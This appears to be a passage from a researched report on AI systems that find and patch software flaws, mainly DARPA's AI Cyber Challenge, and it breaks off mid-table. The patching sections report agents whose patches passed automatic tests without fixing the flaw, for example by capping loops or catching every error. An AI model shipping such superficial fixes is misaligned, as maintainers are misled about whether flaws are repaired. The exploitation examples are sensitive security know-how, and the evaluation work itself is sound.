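Few later attackers have spent two years earning trust, as the xz attacker did. In September 2025 the Shai-Hulud attack spread malicious packages that copied themselves through a registry of open-source software, and the Miasma attack did the same in June 2026. According to an analysis for the Atlantic Council, these attacks target maintainers' accounts and the systems that publish code, and do not depend on flaws in the packages. Shai-Hulud 2.0 stole login credentials and, according to Grabowski and colleagues, compromised thousands of organisations.

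In April 2026, an attack on the software package Axios affected a developer tool at the AI company OpenAI. Investigators link the attack to North Korea. According to the Atlantic Council analysis, it could have allowed someone to misuse the certificate that Macs use to verify OpenAI's software. With that certificate, an attacker could have given malicious software a genuine OpenAI signature, much as Jia Tan gave the xz archive a genuine maintainer's signature.

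Finding more bugs in the packages would not have stopped these attacks. Comparing each new package with its public repository might have stopped them if the thief had changed only the package. Users could also wait a few days before installing a new release, to give someone like Freund time to notice a problem. But waiting would leave them exposed for longer when the release contains an urgent security patch.

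## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025: tasks, scoring and systems

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge for two years with ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. Teams again had to build cyber reasoning systems, but the work had changed a lot since 2016.

The systems now had to defend real open-source projects in C and Java, such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They received source code instead of binaries and could write patches that a maintainer could read. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied language models.

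Teams also stopped attacking each other. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) explains that each system worked independently on projects that the organisers sent it. To prove a flaw, a system only had to submit an input that crashed the program through a harness, without developing the crash into an exploit. This partly answers the criticism that funding for cyberdefense would pay for attack research. DARPA also required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, which helps both maintainers and attackers.

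### The semifinal of August 2024

Forty-two teams competed for seven places in the final. Their systems worked on modified versions of five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and the document reader Apache Tika. DARPA (2024) reports that together the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them. They also found one real bug in SQLite.

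DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results as shares of all the planted flaws, with 37% found and 25% patched. Since the systems found 22 flaws and patched 15, these shares imply that about 60 were planted. The systems patched 68% of the flaws they found, so most of the unpatched flaws were ones that no system had found. These figures pool the work of about 40 systems, and any single system may have done much worse.

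The semifinal rules gave a system little chance to show its skill at repairing flaws if it was poor at finding them. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required a system to submit a crashing input, name the sanitizer that would report the crash, and identify the commit that had introduced the flaw. The system could submit a patch for that flaw only after the organisers' server had confirmed all three.

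The organisers changed several rules for the final:

- Systems could submit a patch without first proving the flaw, and no longer had to identify the commit.
- A patch had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had for that flaw.
- Reporting the same flaw twice no longer counted as an error.
- All projects came from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, and most already had harnesses and build scripts. In the semifinal, the organisers had spent a lot of effort adapting each project.
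- Teams ran their systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the semifinal had allowed three 64-core machines. They could also use models they had trained themselves, which the semifinal had banned.

Testing patches on every team's inputs made superficial repairs much less likely to pass. If a system crashed the FreeBSD routine with a 97-byte credential, its patch could stop that crash by rejecting credentials of exactly 97 bytes. But a rival's 300-byte credential would still crash the program, and the patch would fail. One team's crashing input could therefore defeat another team's patch, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), so teams could still hurt each other indirectly.

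### Four tasks and a budget

After three unscored rehearsals, the final began on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Teams could not touch their systems during that time. Zhang and colleagues, who include competitors and organisers, count 53 challenges. Five had no harnesses and did not affect the score. The other 48 came from 24 projects, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code, and contained 63 planted flaws. The organisers modelled most of these on past flaws but wrote them by hand, so that a language model could not simply recall them from its training data. Eight of the 48 had no planted flaws, but systems could score for real ones.

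The tasks imitated the work of maintaining a project:

- **Full scan.** When a project released a new version, the system had 12 hours to find and patch flaws anywhere the harnesses could reach.
- **Delta scan.** When someone changed the code, the system had six hours to find and patch flaws that the change introduced or exposed. An old flaw counted if, for example, the change switched on a setting that made the faulty code run.
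- **Judging a report.** The organisers sent out 13 reports in SARIF, a standard format for static analysers' warnings, and systems had to judge whether each was correct. Five were wrong.
- **Joining findings.** The system could put a proof, a patch and a report in one *bundle* to show that they concerned the same flaw, which saves a maintainer from working this out.

Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, a combined average of about $2,500 per challenge. A team that overspent either budget earned nothing for later submissions. Up to eight challenges ran at once, so a system had to divide its budget among them with no information about how hard the next ones would be.

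### How the points worked

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the scoring. Each system worked against the clock.

| Submission | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that reliably crashes the program |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A change that removes the flaw and passes the project's tests |
| Judgement of a report | 0.5 to 1 | Correctly calling the report right or wrong |
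| Bundle | −7 to +7 | Correctly pairing findings, with a penalty for any wrong pairing |

For the first three, the system received the maximum multiplied by a time factor:

τ = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

The factor falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. For a report, the clock starts when the report arrives.

A bundle containing a proof and a patch earned half their combined points. Adding a report to both earned 3 more points. A report paired only with a patch earned 2, and a report paired only with a proof earned 1. A bundle could therefore earn at most 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7 points. The largest penalty was 4 points, because under DARPA's guide a bundle with a wrong pairing forfeited the extra points for the report. Zhang and colleagues instead give −7 as the lowest possible score.

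A system that only proved a flaw earned at most 2 points. One that also patched the flaw and bundled the proof with the patch could earn 12 (2 for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle), even without a report. In 2016, by contrast, a good patch could lower a team's score.

Finally, an *accuracy multiplier* reduced the score for each challenge:

challenge score = [1 − (1 − r)⁴] × (proofs + patches + judgements + bundles)

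Here *r* is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. The inaccurate ones were inputs that did not crash the program, patches that fixed nothing, wrong judgements, and extra patches for a flaw the system had already patched. Patches that removed a flaw but failed the project's tests earned no points. They did not affect *r*, though, because developers often revise a patch after a test fails.

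### One challenge, scored in full

Suppose a system has 12 hours for a full scan and finds two flaws, A and B. A correct report about A arrives after four hours. The system patches A but submits two patches for B that do not work.

| Submission | Time | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for A | 3 hours | 2 × 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Patch for A | 6 hours | 6 × 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Judgement of the report | 6 hours | 1 × 0.875 | 0.875 |
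| Bundle of all three | Before the deadline | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) + 3 | 6.125 |
| Proof for B | 9 hours | 2 × 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Two failed patches for B | 9 hours | | 0 |
| **Total before the multiplier** | | | **14.5** |

Five of the seven submissions are accurate, so *r* = 5/7. The multiplier is 1 − (2/7)⁴ = 0.993, and the final score is 14.4.

The two failed patches lowered the system's score by only 0.1 points. A working patch for B at nine hours would have earned 3.75 points, plus 2.5 for a bundle. It therefore made sense to submit patches that would probably fail, as long as the system did not submit too many. Twenty failed patches would have cut *r* to 0.2 and the score to 8.6.

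DARPA wanted to discourage guessing without punishing experiments. The accuracy multiplier is 0.9999 at 90% accuracy, 0.94 at 50% and 0.87 at 40%. A volunteer maintainer would be far less lenient, since someone who receives ten patches and finds that five are useless has wasted much more than 6% of the effort. A system tuned to win the contest might therefore need stricter filters before anyone used it on a real project.

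### From source code to a crash

A finalist's system first built the project and its harnesses, then looked for crashes, usually by running two searches in parallel.

The first search was fuzzing. All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel, and six also used language models to write *seeds*, the inputs from which a fuzzer starts. A model read the harness, worked out what format it expected, and usually wrote a short Python program to produce suitable inputs. The program could calculate values such as lengths and checksums, which a model might get wrong if it wrote the bytes directly. For the FreeBSD routine, such a program could build a valid message around a credential of any length.

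Some systems used a language model again when a fuzzer got stuck. The coverage record shows which code the fuzzer has not reached, and the model can read the condition guarding that code and write an input to satisfy it. Mayhem had used symbolic execution for the same purpose in 2016. Unlike symbolic execution, a language model does not need a mathematical model of every function the program calls, but the input it writes may not work, so the system has to run it to check.

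The second search started from the code. Language models and static analysers listed places in it that looked faulty, called *candidates*, and the system discarded the less likely ones. For each remaining candidate, an agent (a language model that can use tools and act on the results) tried to write an input that crashed the program there. Some systems split this job between two agents. In the FreeBSD case, one would find a message that reached the copying instruction, and the other would then lengthen the credential until it overflowed the buffer.

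This arrangement makes better use of static analysis than sending its warnings straight to a maintainer. A false positive uses up some computing time and model credits, but if no input causes a crash, nobody has to read a report about it.

The agents and the fuzzer could also use each other's inputs. If an agent wrote a message with a 90-byte credential, the message would reach the copying instruction but not overflow the 96 bytes available. The fuzzer could use that message as a seed and cause a crash by inserting a few bytes. In turn, the fuzzer could give the agents inputs that had reached a suspicious line without crashing the program. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Shellphish's system passed inputs or coverage information both ways.

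Different inputs often expose the same flaw, so each system compared crashes, for example by the sequence of functions that were running at the time. It then immediately submitted each proof that seemed to show a new flaw, because later submissions earned fewer points and an accidental duplicate did not reduce accuracy.

### The patch loop

A crash shows where a program failed, but the mistake may be somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar sequence of steps in all seven systems:

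1. **Find the root cause.** Four systems had a separate component for this, which used the sanitizer's report and the surrounding code. The other three left it to the agent that wrote the patch.
2. **Write the patch.** An agent searched the project for relevant code and proposed a change.
3. **Build the program.** If the patched code did not compile, the agent received the error and tried again. Building Wireshark took about eight minutes even on a 128-core machine, so two systems stored parts of earlier builds to save time.
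4. **Test the patch.** The system ran the crashing input again and, in six of the seven systems, the project's own tests. A failure sent the agent back to an earlier step.
5. **Remove duplicates.** Because surplus patches counted as errors, four systems looked for the smallest set of patches that stopped all known crashes.
6. **Submit.** Most systems did this immediately, but Shellphish's waited at least an hour in case a better set appeared.

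Passing step 4 does not prove that a patch is right. Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, calls such patches only "likely correct". In Java, for example, an agent could stop a crash without fixing the flaw by wrapping the program's entry point in code that catches every error. DARPA banned repairs that hide a problem, such as removing every instruction that frees memory to stop a program from freeing the same memory twice. Besides testing patches, its organisers reviewed them after the final.

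Some teams added further checks. Three systems used a language model to judge at least some of the patches. This may catch a bad patch that passes every test, but it can also repeat the mistake of the model that wrote the patch. Shellphish's system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. This check is more independent, since it may find another input that triggers the same flaw, but the patch loses value while the fuzzing runs.

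### Three ways to build a system

The three highest-placed systems, in order, were Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck. They used similar components but gave language models very different amounts of control.

| | Atlantis | Buttercup | RoboDuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Team Atlanta (Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities) | Trail of Bits, a security company | Theori, a security company |
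| Main idea | Combine many independent methods | Follow fixed steps and use models where other tools fall short | Let agents direct most of the work |
| Finding flaws | Several fuzzers, symbolic execution and agents | Fuzzing with model-written seeds, plus an agent that writes crashing inputs | A ranked list of candidates that agents try to crash, plus fuzzing |
| Writing patches | Eight different agents | Agents with separate jobs, including one that reviews failures | An agent that can send questions about the code to another |
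| Patches without a proof | No | No | Yes, after at least 45 minutes |
| Judging reports | Looks for a matching proof | Looks for a matching proof | Looks for a matching candidate |
| Spent on computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |
| Spent on language models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |

The spending figures exaggerate the differences in cost between the designs, because Buttercup and RoboDuck stopped working partway through the final.

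**Atlantis** had separate modules for C, for Java and for code in either language, so one might find a flaw that another missed. Its builders set aside 74% of the model budget for these modules, 25% for patching and 1% for judging reports. Atlantis had eight patching agents, two of which were existing open-source programs, and it stopped as soon as any agent produced a patch that passed its checks. The team also trained a small version of Meta's Llama model to choose which parts of a project a patching agent should read.

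Variety also protected Atlantis against breakdowns. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes Atlantis's patching agents, explains that a single failure could stop a whole system while challenges kept arriving. With eight agents, patching could continue if one failed. But the variety made the system more expensive and complex. Kim and colleagues planned to use about 1,500 processor cores for each full scan and 3,000 for each delta scan.

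**Buttercup**, built by Trail of Bits, used the company's knowledge of security to break the work into small, fixed steps. Trail of Bits avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it expected cheaper ones to be good enough if each had a narrow job. Even so, it spent more on language models than on computing. Requiring proof that a flaw could be triggered before patching it kept out many bad guesses, but it also meant that Buttercup could not repair flaws it detected in the code and failed to trigger. Trail of Bits (2025) credits the system's success to accurately bundling proofs with correct patches.

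**RoboDuck** could attempt such repairs because its whole process was built around a list of candidate bugs, collected from language models and the static analyser Infer. A model classified each candidate, and RoboDuck ranked them by the probability the model assigned to its answer. Agents then tried to prove that the candidates were real and to patch them. RoboDuck also used the list to judge incoming reports. It marked a report as incorrect if it matched no candidate, and changed that answer if evidence appeared later. Atlantis and Buttercup gave no answer on reports they could not match, so they could not score by identifying false ones.

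RoboDuck's approach was riskier because an unproven candidate might not be a real flaw. Theori limited the risk by making the system wait before submitting patches for unproven candidates, and by allowing them only if its earlier patches for proven flaws had done well. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on who receives the patches. The contest penalized occasional mistakes only lightly, but a maintainer has to work out whether the flaw exists before deciding whether the patch fixes it.

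Among the other finalists, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain built 23 separate model-based strategies, and language models wrote over 90% of its system's code. Shellphish, which had also competed in the 2016 contest, linked 53 components. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and program analysis. Lacrosse used fuzzing to find crashes and several language models to write patches.

All seven teams published their systems, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that the systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer exists. The researchers, several of whom had worked on Atlantis, adapted that system to run on a user's own machines. It then found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity, in eight open-source projects.

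## What the AI Cyber Challenge final showed

DARPA announced the winners on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta received $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Together, the seven systems had found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. According to DARPA, they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

### Counting the flaws

DARPA revised its percentages after the announcement because it had miscounted the planted flaws. Carney, the contest's manager, gave a total of 70 in his slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA later corrected this to 63, which Zhang and colleagues also use.

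| | Planted | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, 2024 | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) |
| Final, as first announced | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) |
| Final, as corrected | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |

The correction does not explain where the other seven came from. They may have belonged to the five unscored challenges. The corrected announcement also says that the systems patched 68% of the flaws that teams identified, but 68% is the share of all 63 flaws. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

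Teams did much better in the final than in the semifinal, partly because their systems had improved, but also because they had newer models, much bigger budgets and looser rules for submitting patches.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, 12 in Java projects and six in C, including one in systemd that its maintainers had independently found and fixed. It also counted 11 patches, all for Java projects. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched, and a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev gives 27 confirmed flaws. The counts probably grew because checking and reporting the flaws took months. Most of the 25 look fairly minor. Only two, in curl and Wireshark, are listed as buffer overflows like FreeBSD's, and most of the others are arithmetic overflows or ways to make a program run out of memory.

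### What cost $152

DARPA put the average cost of a competition task at about $152. It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. The total works out to about $6,800 for each of the 53 challenges, so a "task" must be much smaller than a challenge.

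By Carney's definition, $152 is the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement of a report or a bundle. At that rate, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. But the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues give imply only about 430 accurate submissions after duplicates are removed, or roughly $830 each. DARPA probably counted duplicates as successes. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before it crashed.

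A maintainer would care more about the cost per repaired flaw. Together, the seven teams spent about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one of them patched. This overestimates the cost for a single system, because all seven were paying to do the same work. Theori had the lowest cost per accurate patch, at about $1,600 ($31,800 for 20 patches), including the cost of finding the flaws. That is cheap compared with many bug bounties, but it leaves out two years of engineers' salaries.

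### Why Atlantis won

Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. The table gives the points after DARPA's accuracy multiplier.

| System (team) | Proofs | Patches | Reports judged | Bundles | Total | Lost to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 0.4 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 0.6 |
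| RoboDuck (Theori) | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 16.3 |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain) | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 13.5 |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 0.1 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the margin mainly to reliability. Atlantis was visibly ahead by late in the second of the final's seven phases, but it built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped working. The contest's records show no activity from Buttercup after the third phase or from RoboDuck after the fourth. This explanation is more believable because many of the researchers belong to Team Atlanta and could easily have credited Atlantis's design instead.

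Smaller breakdowns also affected the scores. BugBuster earned the second-highest score for proofs but very little for patches, because the component that submitted its patches had a bug. Atlantis itself failed on every challenge based on the document library Apache POI. A low score in the table may therefore reflect a breakdown rather than a lack of ability, and the contest's logs are too incomplete to tell which.

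The Java results are a better guide, since all but one of the planted Java flaws appeared in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. RoboDuck scored highest for proving Java flaws (31.6 points to Atlantis's 27.0), and Atlantis scored highest for patching them (57.5 to RoboDuck's 49.8).

Theori's RoboDuck would have finished second if it had been more accurate. It scored higher than Buttercup before the accuracy multiplier was applied, but only 44% of its submissions were correct, so the multiplier reduced its score by 16.3 points. This cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money.

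BugBuster, which used a language model to judge whether each incoming report was correct, scored highest on this task, with 10 of 13 judgments right. A system that called every report correct would have got 8 right, so a score of 10 on so few reports is weak evidence of skill.

### What a plain fuzzer could find

To see how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer on them, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each harness. They repeated this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run found it.

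| | C | Java | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the plain fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by the fuzzer, found by a competing system | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Finding more than half of the flaws therefore required no language model. The fuzzer had a big advantage, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that led to a flaw, while a competing system had to divide its time among as many as 55 harnesses in one project. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find. They intended the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and the proxy software shadowsocks to test patching and the removal of duplicates.

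Fuzzing did badly on Java partly because the programs took structured input such as XML, and partly because many of the flaws made a program hang or run out of memory. Such flaws are hard for a fuzzer to handle because it depends on speed.

Two of the Java flaws show what language models added. One was in Commons Compress, which unpacks archives. An archive can contain a file whose path includes `../`, meaning "go up one folder", which can place the file outside the folder the user chose. The program cleaned up paths before decoding them, so it could miss `../` written in web-address encoding as `%2e%2e%2f`. A fuzzer that alters bytes at random gets almost no feedback as it approaches such a string. A language model that reads the code can detect that the two steps are in the wrong order and write the encoded path directly.

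The other flaw was in PDFBox, a library for reading PDFs. Its XML parser followed references to outside resources, so a malicious XFA form, which is written in XML, could make the program request an address of the attacker's choosing. Triggering the flaw required a valid PDF containing a valid XFA form with a harmful reference inside it. Random changes to a file usually break the PDF or the XML before they produce such a reference, but the systems could work out the formats from the source code and build a file that met all the requirements.

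Language models were especially useful when a system had information about where to search. Of the 22 flaws that only the competing systems found, 15 were in delta scans, where the system was given the lines that had changed. Atlantis and BugBuster also used *directed fuzzing*, a conventional way of steering a fuzzer towards chosen lines, but in delta scans it found no flaws that systems without it had missed.

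The evidence that the language models helped is fairly good, though indirect, since nobody ran the systems without them. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain looked for flaws with little more than basic fuzzing and language models, and each found several that the plain fuzzer missed. Team Atlanta, which put a lot of engineering into conventional tools, concluded that AI alone was not enough.

### Easy flaws that the systems missed

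The systems together missed only two of the flaws that the plain fuzzer found, but individual systems missed many more. The causes were often mundane:

- Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, nearly a terabyte in all, and some systems ran out of disk space or memory.
- One systemd flaw crashed the program only the second time it ran. Systems that checked an input by running it once threw away valid proofs.
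- A flaw in the video decoder dav1d required a different sanitizer from AddressSanitizer. Several teams had included the right one, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.
- Shadowsocks had five overflows in a single function, and some systems treated them as duplicates of one flaw.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only ran ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent, but ran them reliably, would have finished in the top three. This is a modest improvement on 2016, when a system that did nothing would have come third. Because such a basic system could have placed so high, the ranking is weak evidence of which advanced techniques are worth copying.

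Except for two curl flaws that could be reached only by getting through encryption-like calculations, all the flaws that both the fuzzer and the teams missed were in Java. Six flaws in PDFBox, all reached through the same harness, made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer had found the easiest of the six, it kept triggering that flaw and made no further progress. A system could have patched the flaw temporarily and continued fuzzing, but none tried.

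### Patches that passed every test and were wrong

Zhang and colleagues compared the systems' patching with that of two simpler agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent. MultiRetrieval, one of the eight patching agents in Atlantis, searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. Each agent received an input that triggered the flaw and the sanitizer's report, so neither had to discover the flaw itself.

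The researchers first checked automatically that a patched program compiled, no longer failed on the input and passed its functional tests. Two reviewers then examined the patches by hand.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | 53 of 63 (84%) | 57 of 63 (90%) |
| Flaws with a patch the reviewers accepted | 33 of 63 (52%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |
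| Share of apparent successes that were wrong | 38% | 46% |

The automatic checks ranked the agents in the wrong order. Each agent had three attempts at every flaw, so a maintainer who ran an agent only once on each flaw would probably get fewer correct patches than the agents produced here.

The wrong patches failed in several ways.

Some PDFBox flaws sent the program into an endless loop. Agents often stopped the hang by adding a fixed limit on the number of iterations, without fixing the faulty loop. Such a limit may also cut off the processing of a long, legitimate document.

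A faulty memory function in the photo-metadata library libexif left behind references to memory the program had already freed. Agents added a repair at only one of the places that called the function, so other code that used it could still go wrong.

One patch for the image library libavif stopped a crash but changed the program's output. Pictures had the wrong colours at their edges because the patch mishandled neighbouring pixels used in the colour conversion. The tests did not check for this.

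In systemd, an agent introduced a new flaw by deleting an instruction that freed memory. As a result, the program would slowly use up more and more memory.

Some patches for Wireshark showed a lack of knowledge about network protocols. They relied on the length stated in a packet, which the sender can falsify, when they should have used the length that the program had verified.

A maintainer who knows the code might spot most of these quickly, but only by reading the patch. Automatic patching saves much less work if somebody has to review every patch, but installing patches without review would mean shipping some that don't fix the flaw.

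### How accurate the teams' patches were

The best systems did better than the two baseline agents. Atlantis had 37 counted patches, 84% of them accurate, and Buttercup had 24, 79% of them accurate. All 11 of Artiphishell's were accurate, perhaps because it fuzzed its patched programs, though it may have had easier flaws to fix. BugBuster and Lacrosse submitted too few patches for their accuracy rates to mean much.

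DARPA scored 32% of RoboDuck's 63 patches and 23% of FuzzingBrain's 60 as correct. These figures make their repairs look worse than they were, because DARPA also counted extra patches for the same flaw as errors. Most of the errors came in bursts on one or two challenges, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the systems were writing patches in parallel without removing duplicates.

For the same reason, the teams' rates are not strictly comparable with the baseline agents' 54% to 62%. The baseline agents also attempted all 63 flaws, while a team's system submitted a patch only when it had one. Still, the more accurate systems generally ran checks that the baseline agents did not, such as testing a patch on several crashing inputs or asking a model to criticise it.

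Together, the systems patched 16 flaws that neither baseline agent could. In shadowsocks, three systems repaired overflows they had no proof of. The five overflows were the same mistake repeated in one long function, so a model that had seen one could recognise the others.

A baseline agent patched nine flaws that no team patched. MultiRetrieval, a component of Atlantis, could repair one Wireshark flaw in the laboratory. During the contest, though, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw so that it could keep up with dozens of challenges, and building Wireshark used most of that time.

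Every team failed on the same eleven flaws, including four infinite loops in Java. A program that hangs leaves much less information about where the fault is than one that crashes, and the systems relied heavily on that information.

### Newer tests of patching

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already behind the best models by the time of the final, so newer agents may do considerably better. *Prism* (2026) describes a system in which several teams of agents cooperate on a repair. The system fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge (84%), but finding the right place to make the repair was still a weakness. It fixed only 13 of the 21 flaws (62%) where the code that needed fixing did not appear in the record of the crash, compared with 64 of the other 71 (90%).

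Team Atlanta's *Vincent, One Puzzle for Our Ensemble Toward High-quality Patches* describes cases in which a model correctly identified the cause of a bug but wrote a bad patch.

Results vary widely with how researchers run the test. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), only 25% of about 320 model-written patches both stopped the attack and kept the program working. Another 10% kept it working but left it insecure, and just over half failed on both counts. The researchers checked whether each patch was secure by running an input that triggers the flaw. Claude Code passed the same kind of check on 84% of the contest's flaws. Differences in the flaws, the models and the number of attempts allowed could all contribute to the gap. Neither figure alone is enough to predict how well a new agent will do on another project.

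Stricter checking continues to lower scores. Daniel Vaughan's *PatchBench* (2026) summarises a benchmark of the same name that Shen, Li and colleagues published in September 2026. They found that testing a patch only on the original crashing input inflated agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. At that rate, only about 55 of every 100 patches that stop the crash are real repairs. A similar share of MultiRetrieval's apparent successes survived review, although the checks differed.

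Vaughan also reports that about one fix in four was a memorised patch. An agent may have seen the project's real repair during training and reproduced it, which does not help with flaws that nobody has fixed. The contest's hand-written flaws gave some protection against this. That protection has weakened now that the challenges are becoming public, so high scores on them by newer models deserve some suspicion.

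Human developers also write incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) describes one in PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files, that still let attackers run code. Zhang and colleagues did not ask developers to patch the contest's flaws, so their error rates for machines can't be compared with a human rate. An agent that is wrong 20% of the time might be better or worse than a human maintainer, depending on how careful or tired that person is.

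### What became of the systems

DARPA published four of the systems on the day of the announcement and scheduled the other three for later that month. DARPA and ARPA-H also added $1.4 million in prizes. To earn this money, teams had to show that they had used their technology in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*.

The published systems still depended on the contest's cloud set-up. Chin and colleagues used the OSS-CRS framework to get Atlantis running elsewhere. The framework also lets people combine parts of different finalists' systems, so a maintainer could, for example, pair one team's flaw finder with another's patching agent. This may prove more useful than any complete system, because the finalists performed so unevenly across tasks.

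In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of free software, took on the framework as one of its projects (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). This gives the code a host that does not depend on contest funding or one university group.

Finalists have also used their systems on software outside the final. OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) describes bugs they found in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, which manages printing on many computers. According to daily.dev, FuzzingBrain has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, more than twice as many as Zhang and colleagues count for all seven systems in the final. The figure of 62 is second-hand and does not measure how serious the flaws were.

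Better models may make much of the finalists' engineering unnecessary. Teams built elaborate systems around models such as GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, partly to make up for the models' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but they still recommend combining models with conventional tools, because a model can report a flaw that doesn't exist or give a different answer each time. Reproducing a crash with a fuzzer confirms that a flaw exists, but the final had no equally easy way to confirm that a patch was correct.

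## Bug finding at scale and the repair backlog, 2024–2026

While DARPA's finalists worked mainly on planted flaws, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began running their own systems on software in everyday use. Repairs soon fell behind. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 suspected vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629.

### How the laboratories check their findings

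In October 2024 Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's DeepMind laboratory and Project Zero security team, found an exploitable memory error in the database SQLite. The researchers had given it recent changes to the code and asked it to look for mistakes similar to ones already fixed. It proved the error with an input that made a test build fail, and the maintainers repaired it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google then fuzzed the code for 150 processor-hours without finding the flaw. In August 2025 Google announced 20 more findings in open-source software. The agent had reproduced each flaw itself, and a human expert checked each report before Google sent it.

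CodeMender, which Google announced in October 2025, writes repairs and tests them with fuzzing and static analysis. A language model also compares the old and new code for unwanted changes. Google said that it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months and that its researchers had reviewed every one. That figure leaves out any patches the reviewers rejected, so readers can't estimate CodeMender's error rate from it.

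OpenAI's Aardvark, also from October 2025, starts by working out what a project needs to protect and from whom, then examines changes to the code with that in mind. It tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the program and attaches a patch for a person to review. OpenAI ran its own test and reported that Aardvark found 92% of the flaws in a set of test projects. Ten of the flaws it found in open-source software had received CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue.

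In 2026 OpenAI also gave selected defenders access to stronger models through two programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Maintainers receive the resulting bug reports from many organisations, which makes the reports hard to count. OpenAI's own researchers still look for flaws. Higgins reports in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that in October they found one in PHP, a language that runs much of the web.

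Anthropic's counts are much more detailed. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a restricted group of organisations, roughly 50 by SecurityWeek's count, access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did much of the open-source scanning itself.

Anthropic had begun with memory errors like FreeBSD's because a crash or a sanitizer report can confirm them, whereas a program with a logic error keeps running. Claude reviewed the crashes, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Anthropic's researchers then checked each remaining flaw and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of flaws grew, they brought in outside help.

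Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) describes the process the company used by November. Six outside security firms reproduce findings, judge whether they are real and how serious they are, and write the reports. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything.

The table compares the November figures with the May figures reported in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

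| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
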